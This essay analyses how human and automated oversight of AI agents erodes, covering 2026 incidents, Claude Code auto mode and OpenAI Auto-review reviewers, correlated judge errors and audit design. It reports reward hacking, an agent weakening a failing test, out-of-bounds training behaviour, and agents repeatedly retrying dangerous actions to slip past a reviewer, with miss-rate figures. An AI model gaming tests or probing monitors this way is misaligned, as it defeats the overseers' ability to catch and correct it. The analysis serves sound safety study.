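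The staff's choice between two versions of Mythos 5 may have mattered more. Anthropic trained one version with some early environments designed to teach the model to respect limits, for instance by accepting failure when a task is impossible. The version trained without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Employees found that version much more usable, and Anthropic released it.

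The company now considers this a mistake. In later experiments, it continued training from an intermediate checkpoint on a broader set of these environments. The average score for biased reasoning, on a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (worst), fell from 5.2 to 2.8. It fell only to 4.1 in the released model, which was the version people preferred.

This is a small, well-documented example of a model being selected through approval. The employees were right that the model was more usable, so their approval was not careless. They had clear evidence of the benefit and only a faint sign of the downside, which is roughly how Rasmussen described work moving toward the boundary of safe operation.

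Anthropic's overseers also pushed back when they saw problems. In February they undid three days of training on an earlier model, Mythos Preview, after noticing reward hacking. In April they froze changes to the production training environments for about a month, flagged more than 10% of the environments, and reinstated those only after fixing them. These corrections were not enough to prevent the incidents, two of which involved models older than Mythos 5.

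### Normalization of deviance

The organisation's side of this drift is usually called the *normalization of deviance*. The sociologist Diane Vaughan introduced the term in her study of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after a seal in one of its boosters failed in cold weather. Engineers had seen damage to these seals on earlier flights. Each time a shuttle came back safely, the damage seemed more acceptable, until anyone who wanted to stop a launch had to prove it was unsafe.

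The security researcher Johann Rehberger applied the idea to AI in a December 2025 essay. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (Willison, 2025) quotes him as saying that organisations let unreliable models take consequential actions and gradually stop supervising them because "it worked last time". Rehberger was especially concerned about *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads. If nobody has attacked a system, its clean record is little evidence of how it would cope with an attack. This argument about track records is reasonable, but Rehberger's evidence, as Willison quotes it, is general observation and doesn't measure whether oversight declined.

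*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) compares AI companies with the organisations behind *Challenger*, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, and identifies four mechanisms. Pressure to deliver makes safety work look like an obstacle. Past success gives false assurance. The division of labour keeps warnings from reaching the people who could act on them, a problem Vaughan called structural secrecy. Independent oversight also erodes, as it did when Boeing's own employees did much of the regulator's safety certification.

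The 2026 incidents fit some of these mechanisms better than others. Barkett and colleagues cite the Hugging Face break-in in their discussion of false assurance, but structural secrecy fits it better. OpenAI had seen several signs of trouble beforehand, and one team had information in May that the people in charge in July apparently lacked. The GPT-4o release resembles the reversed burden of proof at NASA. Testers had a vague concern, but the numbers were favourable and the default was to release.

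The theory accounts for only half of joint drift. A booster seal erodes in the same way whether its inspectors take the damage seriously or explain it away. But a model in training can change in response to what its graders and reviewers let through, so an organisation that tolerates a known flaw may end up with a larger one. Barkett and colleagues do not examine that possibility, and their four mechanisms would operate even if the models never changed.

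They acknowledge that the departure of safety staff and the revision of safety policies are consistent with normalization, but also with organisations learning under difficult conditions. As they write, "consistency is not proof". To distinguish the two explanations, they propose comparing successive versions of companies' safety policies. Revisions should follow new safety findings if companies are learning, but should follow competitors' moves and become more permissive if deviance is becoming normal. This would be a useful test, though only of the organisation's side of the drift.

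### Were the warnings visible at the time?

Warning signs are easy to find once you know what went wrong. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) puts the May and June events into a single sequence leading to the break-in. In June, people at OpenAI had only one alert, from one test, among whatever else was happening that day. Barkett and colleagues concede that the full evidence for normalization exists only after the failure it is supposed to predict.

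One way to test the objection is to consider only what someone had seen, recorded or decided beforehand, and not what investigators inferred later.

The Black Hawk case does poorly on this test. The helicopter crews' habits were visible to anyone who compared them with the rules, but people saw them as normal practice and not as a warning. The Uber case does somewhat better. The company knew it had removed the second operator, and it had video that could have revealed inattention, but managers rarely watched it, so it gave little warning.

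The GPT-4o update is the strongest case. The testers' doubts reached the people making the decision, who explicitly considered holding the update back. Those doubts may seem more specific in hindsight than they were, but the testers did have them at the time.

In the Hugging Face incident, most of the evidence about people dates from the time, while most of the evidence about the model was found afterwards. Staff saw the message board in May and June. OpenAI found the rise in out-of-bounds behaviour during training only when it searched old transcripts with monitors it had improved using what it learned from the incident. The later search doesn't invalidate the trend, provided the same monitor examined the early and late parts of the run. But OpenAI knew which behaviour to look for, and a different search might have found other behaviours that rose just as much and did no harm. OpenAI's technical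 report says some early signals "could" have triggered an earlier response, while its summary, published the same day, says "should".

Anthropic had recorded problems with its training environments months before July and had acted on them. It had also reported milder forms of recklessness and biased reasoning in earlier models. But it did not know about the open internet connection, and nothing in its pre-release audits suggested misbehaviour this severe. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, partly because the models had repeatedly stated that they were in a simulation, but by September it thought it had relied too heavily on those statements.

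So the objection does not discredit the warnings, but it has a second part. Like Rasmussen's cases, all five cases are failures, and a warning that came before a failure is informative only if such warnings are less common when nothing goes wrong. Suppose 1% of projects fail badly, and that 90% of those had a warning on record, as did 30% of the projects that went well. A warning then raises the chance of failure from 1% to about 3%. That may justify an investigation, but it does not prove that anyone who carried on was reckless.

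To estimate the missing figure, the 30%, a company would have to review a random sample of the alerts its staff dismissed and count how many led to harm. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published such a count.

| Case | Did the technical side move under pressure? | Did checking weaken? | Did either cause the other? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black Hawks, 1994 | Yes, in how crews flew | Yes | Slightly; controllers tolerated some habits | Mostly parallel drift |
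| Uber, 2018 | Not toward faults its operator would miss | Yes | Automation probably made the operator less vigilant | Drift by the overseers only |
| GPT-4o, 2025 | Yes, probably through user ratings | Not shown; OpenAI overrode testers' doubts | Ratings shaped the model, which then pleased test users | Influence both ways once, but no reinforcing loop shown |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face, 2026 | Yes, in at least one training run | Not shown; checks had gaps and warnings did not reach leaders | Missed warnings may have let training reinforce the behaviour | Possible one-way influence, from overseers to model |
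| Anthropic, 2026 | Mixed evidence | Yes, vetting fell behind | Flawed environments stayed in training; visible problems led to more checking | Probable influence from overseers to model, with a corrective response |

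## When the reviewer is another AI model

In some of these cases, people had too much to watch or stopped paying attention. The strongest practical response is to have a model do the reviewing, since it does not get bored or tired. Anthropic and OpenAI both did this for their coding agents in 2026.

### How auto mode decides

In Claude Code's *auto mode*, a second model reviews the agent's actions before they run. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code first applies the user's own rules, which can allow an action, forbid it or require the user's approval. It then lets the agent read files and edit those inside the project without review, except in a few protected locations. Nearly everything else, including most shell commands, goes to the reviewer.

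By default, the reviewer blocks actions such as sending secrets to an outside address, deploying to production, irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session, and merging a code change that no person has approved. The agent is notified of each block and usually looks for another way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in total, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) explains the original design. The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot talk it into approving something. The reviewer first uses a quick filter to flag anything doubtful, then reasons only about the flagged actions.

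| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Dangerous actions missed (52 real actions) |
|---|---|---|
| Quick filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage cuts false alarms by a factor of 21 but also lets more dangerous actions through. The test included only 52 dangerous actions, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

This reviewer guards against dangerous actions and doesn't check the quality of the work. The agent in the opening example could weaken the failing test without any review of the edit, because the test file is inside the project. A person or a model still has to review the finished code. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Ship* (2026) announced in November that Claude can review pull requests, fix them and approve those that a team's policy allows.

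### From option to default

Auto mode began as an option in March 2026. Hall (2026) reported in *PSA* that it became the default for individual and team plans on 14 August. By late November, terminal sessions on every plan started in auto mode by default, except at organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for US health-privacy law.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's equivalent, Auto-review. With it, OpenAI's coding agent Codex stops for human approval about 200 times less often than in manual mode. In the paper's illustration, 720 of 10,000 actions needed permission to go outside a restricted environment. The reviewer approved 713 of them, and only 3 ended with a question to the user.

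That is an approval rate of 99%, higher than the 97% for people using Claude Code. We can infer little about the catch rate from either figure, because most of the actions are harmless.

*Auto mode for Claude Code* (Willison, 2026) quotes the default rules at launch, which blocked an agent from pushing code directly to a project's main branch because this bypasses review. The current defaults allow such pushes, although a project's own protections still apply. Claude Code also used to end an unattended session after repeated blocks, but now it refuses the action and the agent keeps working.

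Both changes go in the direction Rasmussen's model predicts, since a needless block annoys users immediately, while a missed danger may never be discovered. But Anthropic has also added many new blocks, including several on access to the host machine's credentials, and a list of rules does not show which changes matter more.

### Harm in flagged sessions

Besides the tester study, the main evidence for auto mode is Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions from real work. Serious unrequested harm appeared in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. Harm counted as serious if it scored at least 7 out of 10, which meant production-level damage such as deleting rows from a live database. A separate score measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Manually approved sessions had the higher rate of unrequested harm at every severity level Anthropic tested.

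The sample included only flagged sessions from accounts that had opted in to data use, so the percentages don't give the risk in an ordinary session. If the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto-mode sessions, and 63 in each mode contained serious harm, the rates would be 6.3% and 2.4% for the same number of harmful sessions. Anthropic doesn't report the number of flagged sessions or the total in each mode, so the bias could run in either direction.

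Users' permission rules are another complication. They let some commands run without a prompt, and auto mode sets aside the broadest of them. Some of the harm in "manually approved" sessions may therefore have come from commands that nobody was asked to approve. Preventing that harm would be a real benefit of auto mode, but part of the benefit would come from setting aside bad rules rather than from better judgement.

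The grader was also a model. If it shared the reviewer's blind spots, it would tend to miss the harm that the reviewer had let through. These blind spots could explain the whole gap only if the grader detected harm in auto mode sessions 38% as often as in manual ones (2.4 / 6.3). That difference is large, so shared blind spots probably don't explain the whole gap.

### The misses that remain

Willison pointed out in August that auto mode still let through 11% of the dangerous commands in the tester study. He accepted that it works better than constantly asking people for approval, but wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security results. In March he had argued for firm limits on what an agent can reach, because a model's judgement can vary from one run to the next. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), an outside test, found many more misses on deliberately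 ambiguous requests. Anthropic has since strengthened the reviewer.

How much the 11% matters depends partly on how much more work people hand over to agents. In the tester study, the reviewer let through about an eighth as many dangerous commands as people did, so if switching to auto mode led agents to attempt eight times as many dangerous actions, about as many would get through as before. Anthropic reports that auto mode users on business plans produce about 25% more pull requests, a much smaller increase.

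For a careful person, a much smaller rise in attempts is enough to make auto mode the less safe option. If someone would have caught 80% of the dangerous commands, auto mode lets more through once attempts rise by more than about 80%. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for people who review every action carefully, and it recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

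In most of the misses that Anthropic examined in March, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" does not authorise an agent to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic had tried changing the reviewer's instructions but had not found a fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

### Supervising the reviewer

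Fatigue no longer affects individual approvals, but people still have to decide how far to trust the reviewer. In *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck (2026) interviewed staff at three companies that use auto mode. An engineer at Nuro runs three or four sessions at once and checks in when needed. A manager at Garner Health said employees no longer have to monitor their agents for hours. At Gusto, auto mode blocked at least one action in about 10% of recent sessions. One engineer there said that seeing it block actions "at the right time" gave the team confidence to move quickly.

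The actions an AI reviewer blocks are evidence that it catches some dangers, but the engineers can't see how many it misses. A reviewer that caught half as many might still seem to step in at the right moments. Unless something visibly breaks, each miss enters the record as a task completed safely.

The people in these interviews still paid some attention. Another Gusto engineer leaves auto mode when working on production infrastructure and verifies each action by hand, a sensible response to higher stakes. But Anthropic presumably chose satisfied customers for the article, and a single interview cannot show whether someone's habits are changing. Trębacz and colleagues say that the growing use of Auto-review inside OpenAI gives them increasing confidence in it, but use could equally be growing because people dislike prompts.

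Supervising an AI reviewer also takes human attention. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August the company's interactive agents worked six hours for every hour worked by an employee. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. Many now build tools to monitor agents instead. In *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, Hochstein (2026) connects this with an old idea in safety research, that automation changes people's work rather than simply reducing it.

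Part of that work is responding when the reviewer blocks something. If one in 1,000 of the actions it reviews is dangerous, then at the March error rates it would block about 8 dangerous actions and 40 harmless ones out of every 10,000, so five in six blocks would be false alarms. Anthropic advises users in its documentation that repeated blocks usually mean the reviewer lacks information about their systems. A person who gets a prompt after three blocks therefore has good reason to expect another false alarm, and may approve a dangerous action without looking at it carefully. Anthropic's staff made a similar mistake when they dismissed correct flags on training environments.

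People may also defer to the model's opinion. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), a randomised trial with 50 professional analysts, found that they chose the option the agent had been assigned to favour 86% of the time. Nobody seems to have followed people supervising an automated reviewer long enough to learn whether they check it less over the months.

### Models that make the same mistakes

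A second model adds most protection if it makes different mistakes from the first. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes on multiple-choice questions. In one set of 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the wrong answers. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them.

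Kim and colleagues then had some models grade the others without an answer key. The graders overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, because a grader marks a wrong answer as right if it would have given that answer too. They also underrated models more accurate than themselves.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, set out to separate similarity from accuracy. Two good models will agree often simply because both are usually right. In its basic form, their measure is

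(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

where the expected figure is for two models of the same accuracy that err independently. If each is right 90% of the time, they should both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, which makes 82%. If they in fact match on 91%, the measure is 0.09 / 0.18, or 0.5. The full version also considers which wrong answer each model gives and how much probability it assigns to each option.

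In one study, all nine AI judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One Qwen judge rated 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, but on the multiple-choice version of the test, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

Adding more judges helps less when their errors are correlated. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten model judges. The standard formula for the equivalent number of independent judges is *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*), where *n* is the number of judges and *r* is the correlation. Here it gives 10 / 2.89, or about 3.5, which matches their result. At that correlation, no number of judges would be equivalent to more than 1 / 0.21, or about five, independent ones.

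Using a different kind of judge may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with models built for making decisions and found that their errors overlapped too. The overlap persisted with each vendor's more capable models. Some of these "errors" may be reasonable disagreements with the human raters, but the study could not determine how many.

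Most of this research concerns exam questions and grading, so it gives no direct estimate for permission decisions. But in auto mode, one Claude model normally checks another, and the reviewer's typical miss looks like a shared error. The agent takes a vague remark as permission to do something drastic, and then the reviewer does the same. Withholding the agent's explanation prevents the agent from persuading the reviewer, but the reviewer can still reach the same wrong conclusion by itself. People share some of these errors too, since the testers in Anthropic's study also did worse on the commands that the reviewer missed.

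### Training on the reviewer's verdicts

In auto mode and Auto-review, the reviewing model's verdict determines whether an action runs. Neither company describes using these verdicts as training reward, so the link from approval to reward may not exist here. If a company did use them, fatigue would not degrade the reward signal, but its blind spots would be the same for every user and session.

Suppose a tired person misses a random 11% of each kind of unauthorised action. With the rewards used earlier, where a shortcut raises the expected reward only if the catch rate is below 15%, training would make every kind rarer. Now suppose a model catches everything except one kind of action, which makes up 11% of the total. Its overall catch rate is also 89%, but training would reinforce the kind it misses. Real reviewers fall between these extremes, and the misread permissions suggest that auto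 mode's misses are not random.

The grading results also suggest that training on a judge's marks can pull a model toward the judge's errors. A judge that marks an answer wrong because it would have answered differently will penalise a model for being right where the judge is mistaken. In Goel and colleagues' experiments, strong models trained on a weaker model's labels improved more when the two were less alike, which is a reason to pair an agent with a reviewer unlike itself.

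Auto mode's reviewer does not read the agent's reasoning, so a penalty based on the reviewer's verdicts would not directly punish a model for mentioning a shortcut, unlike the penalty in Google's accidental experiment.

An agent might also probe a reviewer's limits within a session, without any training. Codex receives a reason for each denial, and in more than half of cases it then finds an acceptable solution. But a retry can also be another attempt at something dangerous. If an agent kept proposing dangerous variants and the reviewer had an independent 11% chance of missing each one, the chance of at least one getting through would be about 30% after three attempts and about 90% after 20. So it matters that both systems step in after repeated denials. Trębacz and colleagues say that OpenAI monitors for attempts to game its reviewer, but they don't say how often it finds them. They also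 warn that Auto-review does not protect against a model that strategically hides its intent.

In the tests, an automated reviewer caught more than tired people did, under the conditions Anthropic chose. The tests did not measure how the reviewer would perform after an agent had been trained for many rounds against its verdicts. The closest experiment is Agarwal and colleagues' game between a coding model and an auditing model. In that game, an auditor that never tired was not enough to make wrong code rarer while the rewards stayed fixed.

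Developers also replace both the agent and the reviewer with newer models. If more capable models share more errors, as Kim and Goel's comparisons suggest, the reviewer could miss a growing share of the agent's mistakes even though neither model trains against the other. This would be parallel drift, with the new generations of models as its common cause. It would not necessarily make the system less safe. If dangerous actions fell from 40 to 10 per 100,000 while the share the reviewer missed rose from 11% to 30%, the number missed would still fall from 4.4 to 3 per 100,000.

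## Measures that break the link between the two drifts

A company can interrupt joint drift at four points. It can keep checking as much even when the AI has a good record, keep its reviewers able to spot faults, keep careless approvals out of training, and stop rewarding people for approving work without checking it properly.

Mitchell and colleagues compiled a broad inventory of measures from research on automation, human factors and interface design. The last column of the table below shows which link each measure mainly acts on.

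| Category | Measures | Main target |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic friction | Recording one's own view before seeing the agent's; choosing when to see its output; probing questions at high-stakes moments; explicit verification before consequential actions | Ability to detect faults |
| Decision design | Limits on what the agent may do alone; review in batches; automated pre-checks; interfaces that direct attention | Ability to detect faults |
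| Behavioural monitoring | Tracking review times and disagreement rates; tracking requests for evidence*; seeded faults; comparing the agent's style with the user's fatigue*; audits | Checking that depends on the record; careless approval in training |
| Training and exercises | Regular work without AI; practice in evaluating output; learning to notice one's own flagging attention | Ability to detect faults |
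| Workload and scheduling | Breaks, rotation and shifts | Ability to detect faults |
| Role design | Qualified reviewers; reviewers who do not benefit from approval; no output targets that discourage scrutiny | Motives to approve |

The two measures marked with asterisks are the paper's own proposals and have not been tested. The others come from earlier research, much of it on other kinds of automation, and the paper does not test them on people overseeing agents either.

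### Random audits at a fixed rate

To keep checks from declining when the agent has a good record, a company can decide in advance how much of the agent's work to audit and choose the items at random. Auditors examine the work after the usual review, so they also find faults that reviewers approved, and they report the number of faults per item audited. In the two-equation model, such a rule damped the swings if it was strong enough to withstand pressure from the workload.

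*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) recommends recording what kind of review each sampled piece of work received, how much AI helped with that review, and whether any defects were found during review, before production or afterwards. If the amount of review has not changed, a rise in defects suggests that the agent's work now needs more review. Without that record, nobody could tell whether the agent or the review had changed.

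Suppose 2% of an agent's work has contained faults, and the company wants to notice a rise to 4%. If it knows the old rate well, 400 random audits are enough for a useful test. The audits should find about 8 faults at the old rate and 16 at the new one, so the company could investigate whenever it finds 13 or more. It would then notice the rise 81% of the time and raise a false alarm 6% of the time if nothing had changed.

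Usually the old rate is uncertain too, and the company has to compare two samples. The standard formula for the number of audits in each is

*n* = [1.96√(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two fault rates and *p̄* is their average. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of noticing a real difference. For 2% and 4%, *n* is about 1,140. If auditors catch only half the faults, they see rates of 1% and 2%, and *n* rises to about 2,320.

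| | Total audits | Hours at 2 minutes each | Hours at 10.8 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old rate known | 400 | 13 | 72 |
| Both rates estimated | 2,280 | 76 | 410 |
| Both rates estimated, half of faults caught | 4,640 | 155 | 835 |

The 10.8 minutes is the average time participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study spent on tasks where they caught the silent fault, so the right-hand column is probably closer to the time a serious audit takes.

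These numbers hardly depend on how much work the agent does, so small teams take much longer to reach them. A company that completes 20,000 tasks a week and audits 5% of them has 400 audits within three days. At the same rate, a team that completes 200 tasks a week needs 40 weeks, by which time it will probably be using a different model. Small teams would have to pool their audits or check a much larger share of their tasks.

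An audit that examines only the result can also miss faults. Passi and Singh, in *The Oversight Fallacy*, describe their fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that was testing coding agents. One task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The agent should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged those. Instead it used one fly's data to represent the whole group. That fly happened to be close to average, so the answer fell within the permitted range and the researchers at first counted the task as a success.

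Reading everything an agent did is rarely practical. Passi and Singh cite a system of five agents that exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents. A researcher in the laboratory relied on quicker checks, such as plotting the movements of a fly's left and right legs, which should alternate when it walks. But a plot can look plausible even when the data are mislabeled. Python numbers video frames from zero and MATLAB from one, so an agent that moves data between them can attach every label to the wrong frame.

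Auditors can also keep auditing the same share of files while checking each one less carefully. They have deadlines too, and one who spends thirty seconds on each file still meets a target of 5%. They then find fewer faults, and the fall in the reported fault rate can be mistaken for an improvement. To detect this, the company has to know how many faults its auditors miss.

### Seeded faults and airport X-rays

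Airports have long measured this with *threat image projection*, which inserts pre-recorded images of weapons and bombs into the X-ray images of passengers' bags, usually in 1–4% of them. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and learns at once whether it was fictional. The airport can then estimate each screener's catch rate. The inserted images also make threats less rare, which should reduce the low-prevalence effect.

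In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million of these projections, shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They also had the results of covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through security. Screeners who caught more fictional threats did better in the covert tests, with nearly 50% higher odds of passing for each standard deviation increase in their score.

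So the scores measure a real ability, but they exaggerate it. Screeners caught 79% of the items in the covert tests and a higher share of the projected ones. The evidence that projections make people better at the job is weaker. Scores rose over the four years, but experience, training or better recruitment could explain that. So could familiarity with the images, since the airport had to replace only a small part of its library each year. As more screeners approached a perfect score, the test also became less useful for distinguishing between them.

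Luck matters a great deal in a small sample. *Reliability* is the share of the variation in people's scores that comes from real differences between them. While the average score was below 90%, about 100 projections per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is adequate for a first indication. Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8 if a score has consequences for the person. They found that a standard formula predicted the effect of sample size well. If a test has reliability *r*, a test *k* times as long has reliability

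*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

By this formula, a reliability of 0.7 with 100 projections rises to 0.82 with 200 but falls to 0.32 with 20. If a manager planted 20 faults for each reviewer and ranked the reviewers by score, the ranking would mostly reflect luck.

At the airport's rate of 2.9%, a reviewer has to review about 3,450 items to see 100 seeded faults. A developer who answers 100 permission prompts a day would review that many in seven working weeks, but someone who reviews ten code changes a week would need more than six years. For code review, a company can therefore realistically measure a team but not each member. If a team catches half of 100 seeded faults, the margin of error on its catch rate is about 10 percentage points.

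AI companies have not published even a measurement of this kind for their own safety reviewers. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) report that Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, of which people review about 50. Anthropic says it did not extensively evaluate this human review, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for its reviewers as future work. Pistillo and colleagues propose planting flaws, such as a backdoored code change, throughout the agents' work and counting how many get past both the monitors and the human reviewers. They point out that US clinical laboratories already have to test samples whose results the regulator knows but the laboratory does not.

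They also warn that such tests probably overstate real detection, because people behave differently when they suspect a test. Seeded faults can be too easy to recognise. Buser and colleagues cite earlier research in which screeners thought about a third of the projected images at one airport looked unrealistic. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger studied this problem in a simulated screening task with security officers in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*.

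*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that AI systems are likely to make different kinds of mistakes from humans, and that reviewers may struggle to identify them. Someone who invents faults to plant as a test for reviewers will tend to invent the kinds that humans make. Planting real faults that earlier reviewers missed would be a better test, although it would still leave out the kinds that nobody has ever found.

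The company also has to remove each planted fault before release and discard any approval of it. If a reviewer misses a planted backdoor and the company trains its model on the approval, it rewards the model for the backdoor.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest giving reviewers who miss seeds a break, a different task or retraining. They caution that tracking these misses is workplace surveillance, and that a company could reuse the data in performance reviews. They also cite Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being reliable once people have a reason to aim for it. For example, reviewers can leave the review window open over lunch if their manager tracks review times, or reject a few harmless changes if the manager tracks disagreement. Some airports already reward or penalise screeners according to their scores.

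Pooling results by working conditions instead of by person can reduce both problems. If reviewers as a group catch fewer seeded faults in their third hour, the company has a reason to shorten shifts without having to score individuals. But people seem to benefit from learning what they missed, as the participants in the Python study did, so each reviewer could see their own results without the manager seeing them.

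### Fewer decisions and more time for each

A seeded fault reveals poor checking, but reviewers who lack the time to check properly will still miss faults. Mitchell and colleagues suggest letting the agent finish a logical unit of work, then present all the changes together, instead of asking about each step. Users of Claude Code reject plans far more often than permission prompts. This may be because people think harder about larger decisions, or just because they find more to object to in a plan.

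Reviewing an agent's work in batches gives the overseer more time for each decision. Someone with 40 minutes a day for oversight can spend 12 seconds on each of 200 approval prompts or 5 minutes on each of 8 batches. A reviewer may also notice that two changes in a batch look harmless separately but are dangerous together. But a mistake in the first step can spoil everything after it, and the review comes too late if the agent has already deleted the database. Actions that are hard to reverse still need approval in advance, or a limit that prevents the agent from taking them at all.

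Setting such limits takes work. In the biology laboratory, the researchers debated how much of the scientific method to spell out before the agent began. With short instructions, the agent could make bad assumptions, but writing long ones meant doing some of its thinking for it. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with short instructions but cost more to run with long ones. Users also tend to loosen limits as they add permission rules, and batches can grow until a reviewer is skimming 3,000 lines instead of 30 prompts.

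Limiting review load is a more direct remedy, but it may not help much with permission prompts, because Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands even early in a session. The limit also has to apply to the agent's output. If reviewers stop after 50 items while the agent keeps producing 200, the other 150 either wait or go through unreviewed, and a manager with a deadline will be tempted to let them through. The backlog would be worse in a surge, such as the incident Pistillo and colleagues imagine, which produces 5,000 flags. Clearing them at 50 a week would take nearly two years, though a company would presumably find extra reviewers.

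Companies can sometimes reduce how much work people must review by choosing a different system, but accuracy alone may not show which system needs less review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%, a difference of 96 reviews per 1,000 tasks.

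Airports commonly rotate their screeners. Those in Buser and colleagues' study changed position about every 20 minutes, but the study did not test whether this helped. Rotating code reviewers takes more effort, because a new reviewer has to learn what the agent is working on. A new reviewer might be less influenced by the agent's good record, although they would probably know of it through the product's reputation.

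Regular practice without AI has the weakest support, mainly because researchers have not yet established how much skill people lose by delegating. It is still a sensible precaution, given the worry of Mitchell and colleagues that an organisation could end up with nobody who understands the work well enough to oversee it. Half a day every two weeks would take 5% of a programmer's time and would be easy to cancel in a busy month. Finding faults in someone else's code is a slightly different skill from writing code, so some of the practice should be reviewing code with known faults and then seeing the answers.

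### Separating approval from reward

Better reviewing reduces careless approval but won't eliminate it. A company can keep the remaining careless approvals from shaping the model by using approval only as permission to proceed, not as a training reward. The reward then has to come from another source, such as automated tests or a small panel that reviews a sample of the work without deadlines.

The drawback is that users' reactions contain useful information, as the Qwen developers showed when they improved a model by training on them. A compromise is to learn from complaints and rejections, which usually mean the user noticed something, and to treat an unexplained approval as missing data. This could introduce its own bias, since users complain only about faults they can see.

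Mitchell and colleagues accept training on people's preferences only if the company audits approval signals against independent measures of oversight quality. The company could go further and weight each approval by the catch rate measured with seeded faults. In the earlier example, alert overseers catch 17% of shortcuts, tired ones catch 5%, and training favors shortcuts when the catch rate is below 15%. If each group supplies half the feedback, the average catch rate is 11% with equal weights and 14.3% with weights proportional to the catch rate, so training favors shortcuts either way. Discarding the tired overseers' feedback raises the average to 17%, and training then makes shortcuts rarer.

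Moderate weighting can therefore fail where a strict cut-off works, though the cut-off discards half the data. The example also assumes that the company knows who was tired. The company could estimate this by pooling seeded faults by how long people had been reviewing, which again avoids scoring individuals.

Careful people also make mistakes, which remain after careless approvals are removed. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* points out that training on people's judgements favours work that looks correct to them, so the remaining errors are ones that later human review is unlikely to catch. If the same people use the same methods to supply the reward and then audit the result, the audit will miss the same kinds of errors as the training. OpenAI had a similar problem when users' approval helped both to train the GPT-4o update and to justify releasing it. The separation therefore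 has to cover the decision to release a model as well as the reward.

### Reviewers who gain nothing from approval

A reviewer can benefit from skipping a check if someone else bears the loss. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that whoever oversees an agent should not benefit from approving its work, and that companies should drop output targets that discourage scrutiny. They report no trial of either measure. A developer working alone can't follow the first recommendation, because the same person uses and oversees the agent.

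The inspection game suggests why a reviewer's incentives matter. In the earlier example, doubling the penalty for breaking a rule left the violation rate at 25%. Doubling the inspector's gain from each catch, from 4 points to 8, lowers the equilibrium rate to 12.5%, because inspecting becomes worthwhile at a lower rate of violations. Halving the points the inspector loses on each inspection has the same effect. However, reviewers paid per catch are likely to report trivial faults, so making inspection easier may be the better choice.

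A separate reviewer costs money and knows less about the task. The reviewer can also become less independent if they report to the manager whose release is late. Passi and Singh stress that oversight requires authority as well as time. They want organisations to specify who can halt an agent, revoke its credentials, demand a rerun or contest a result before anyone relies on it. They also recommend securing rights to logs and independent assessment before adopting an agent, since a supplier may be less forthcoming after an accident. They warn that without such powers, a reviewer mainly serves to take the blame. These recommendations draw on fieldwork and interviews, which show how oversight fails in practice but do not measure how much each remedy would help.

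### What Article 14 requires

Law could make some of this compulsory. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. According to Mitchell and colleagues' summary, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the system's output, override or disregard it, and intervene.

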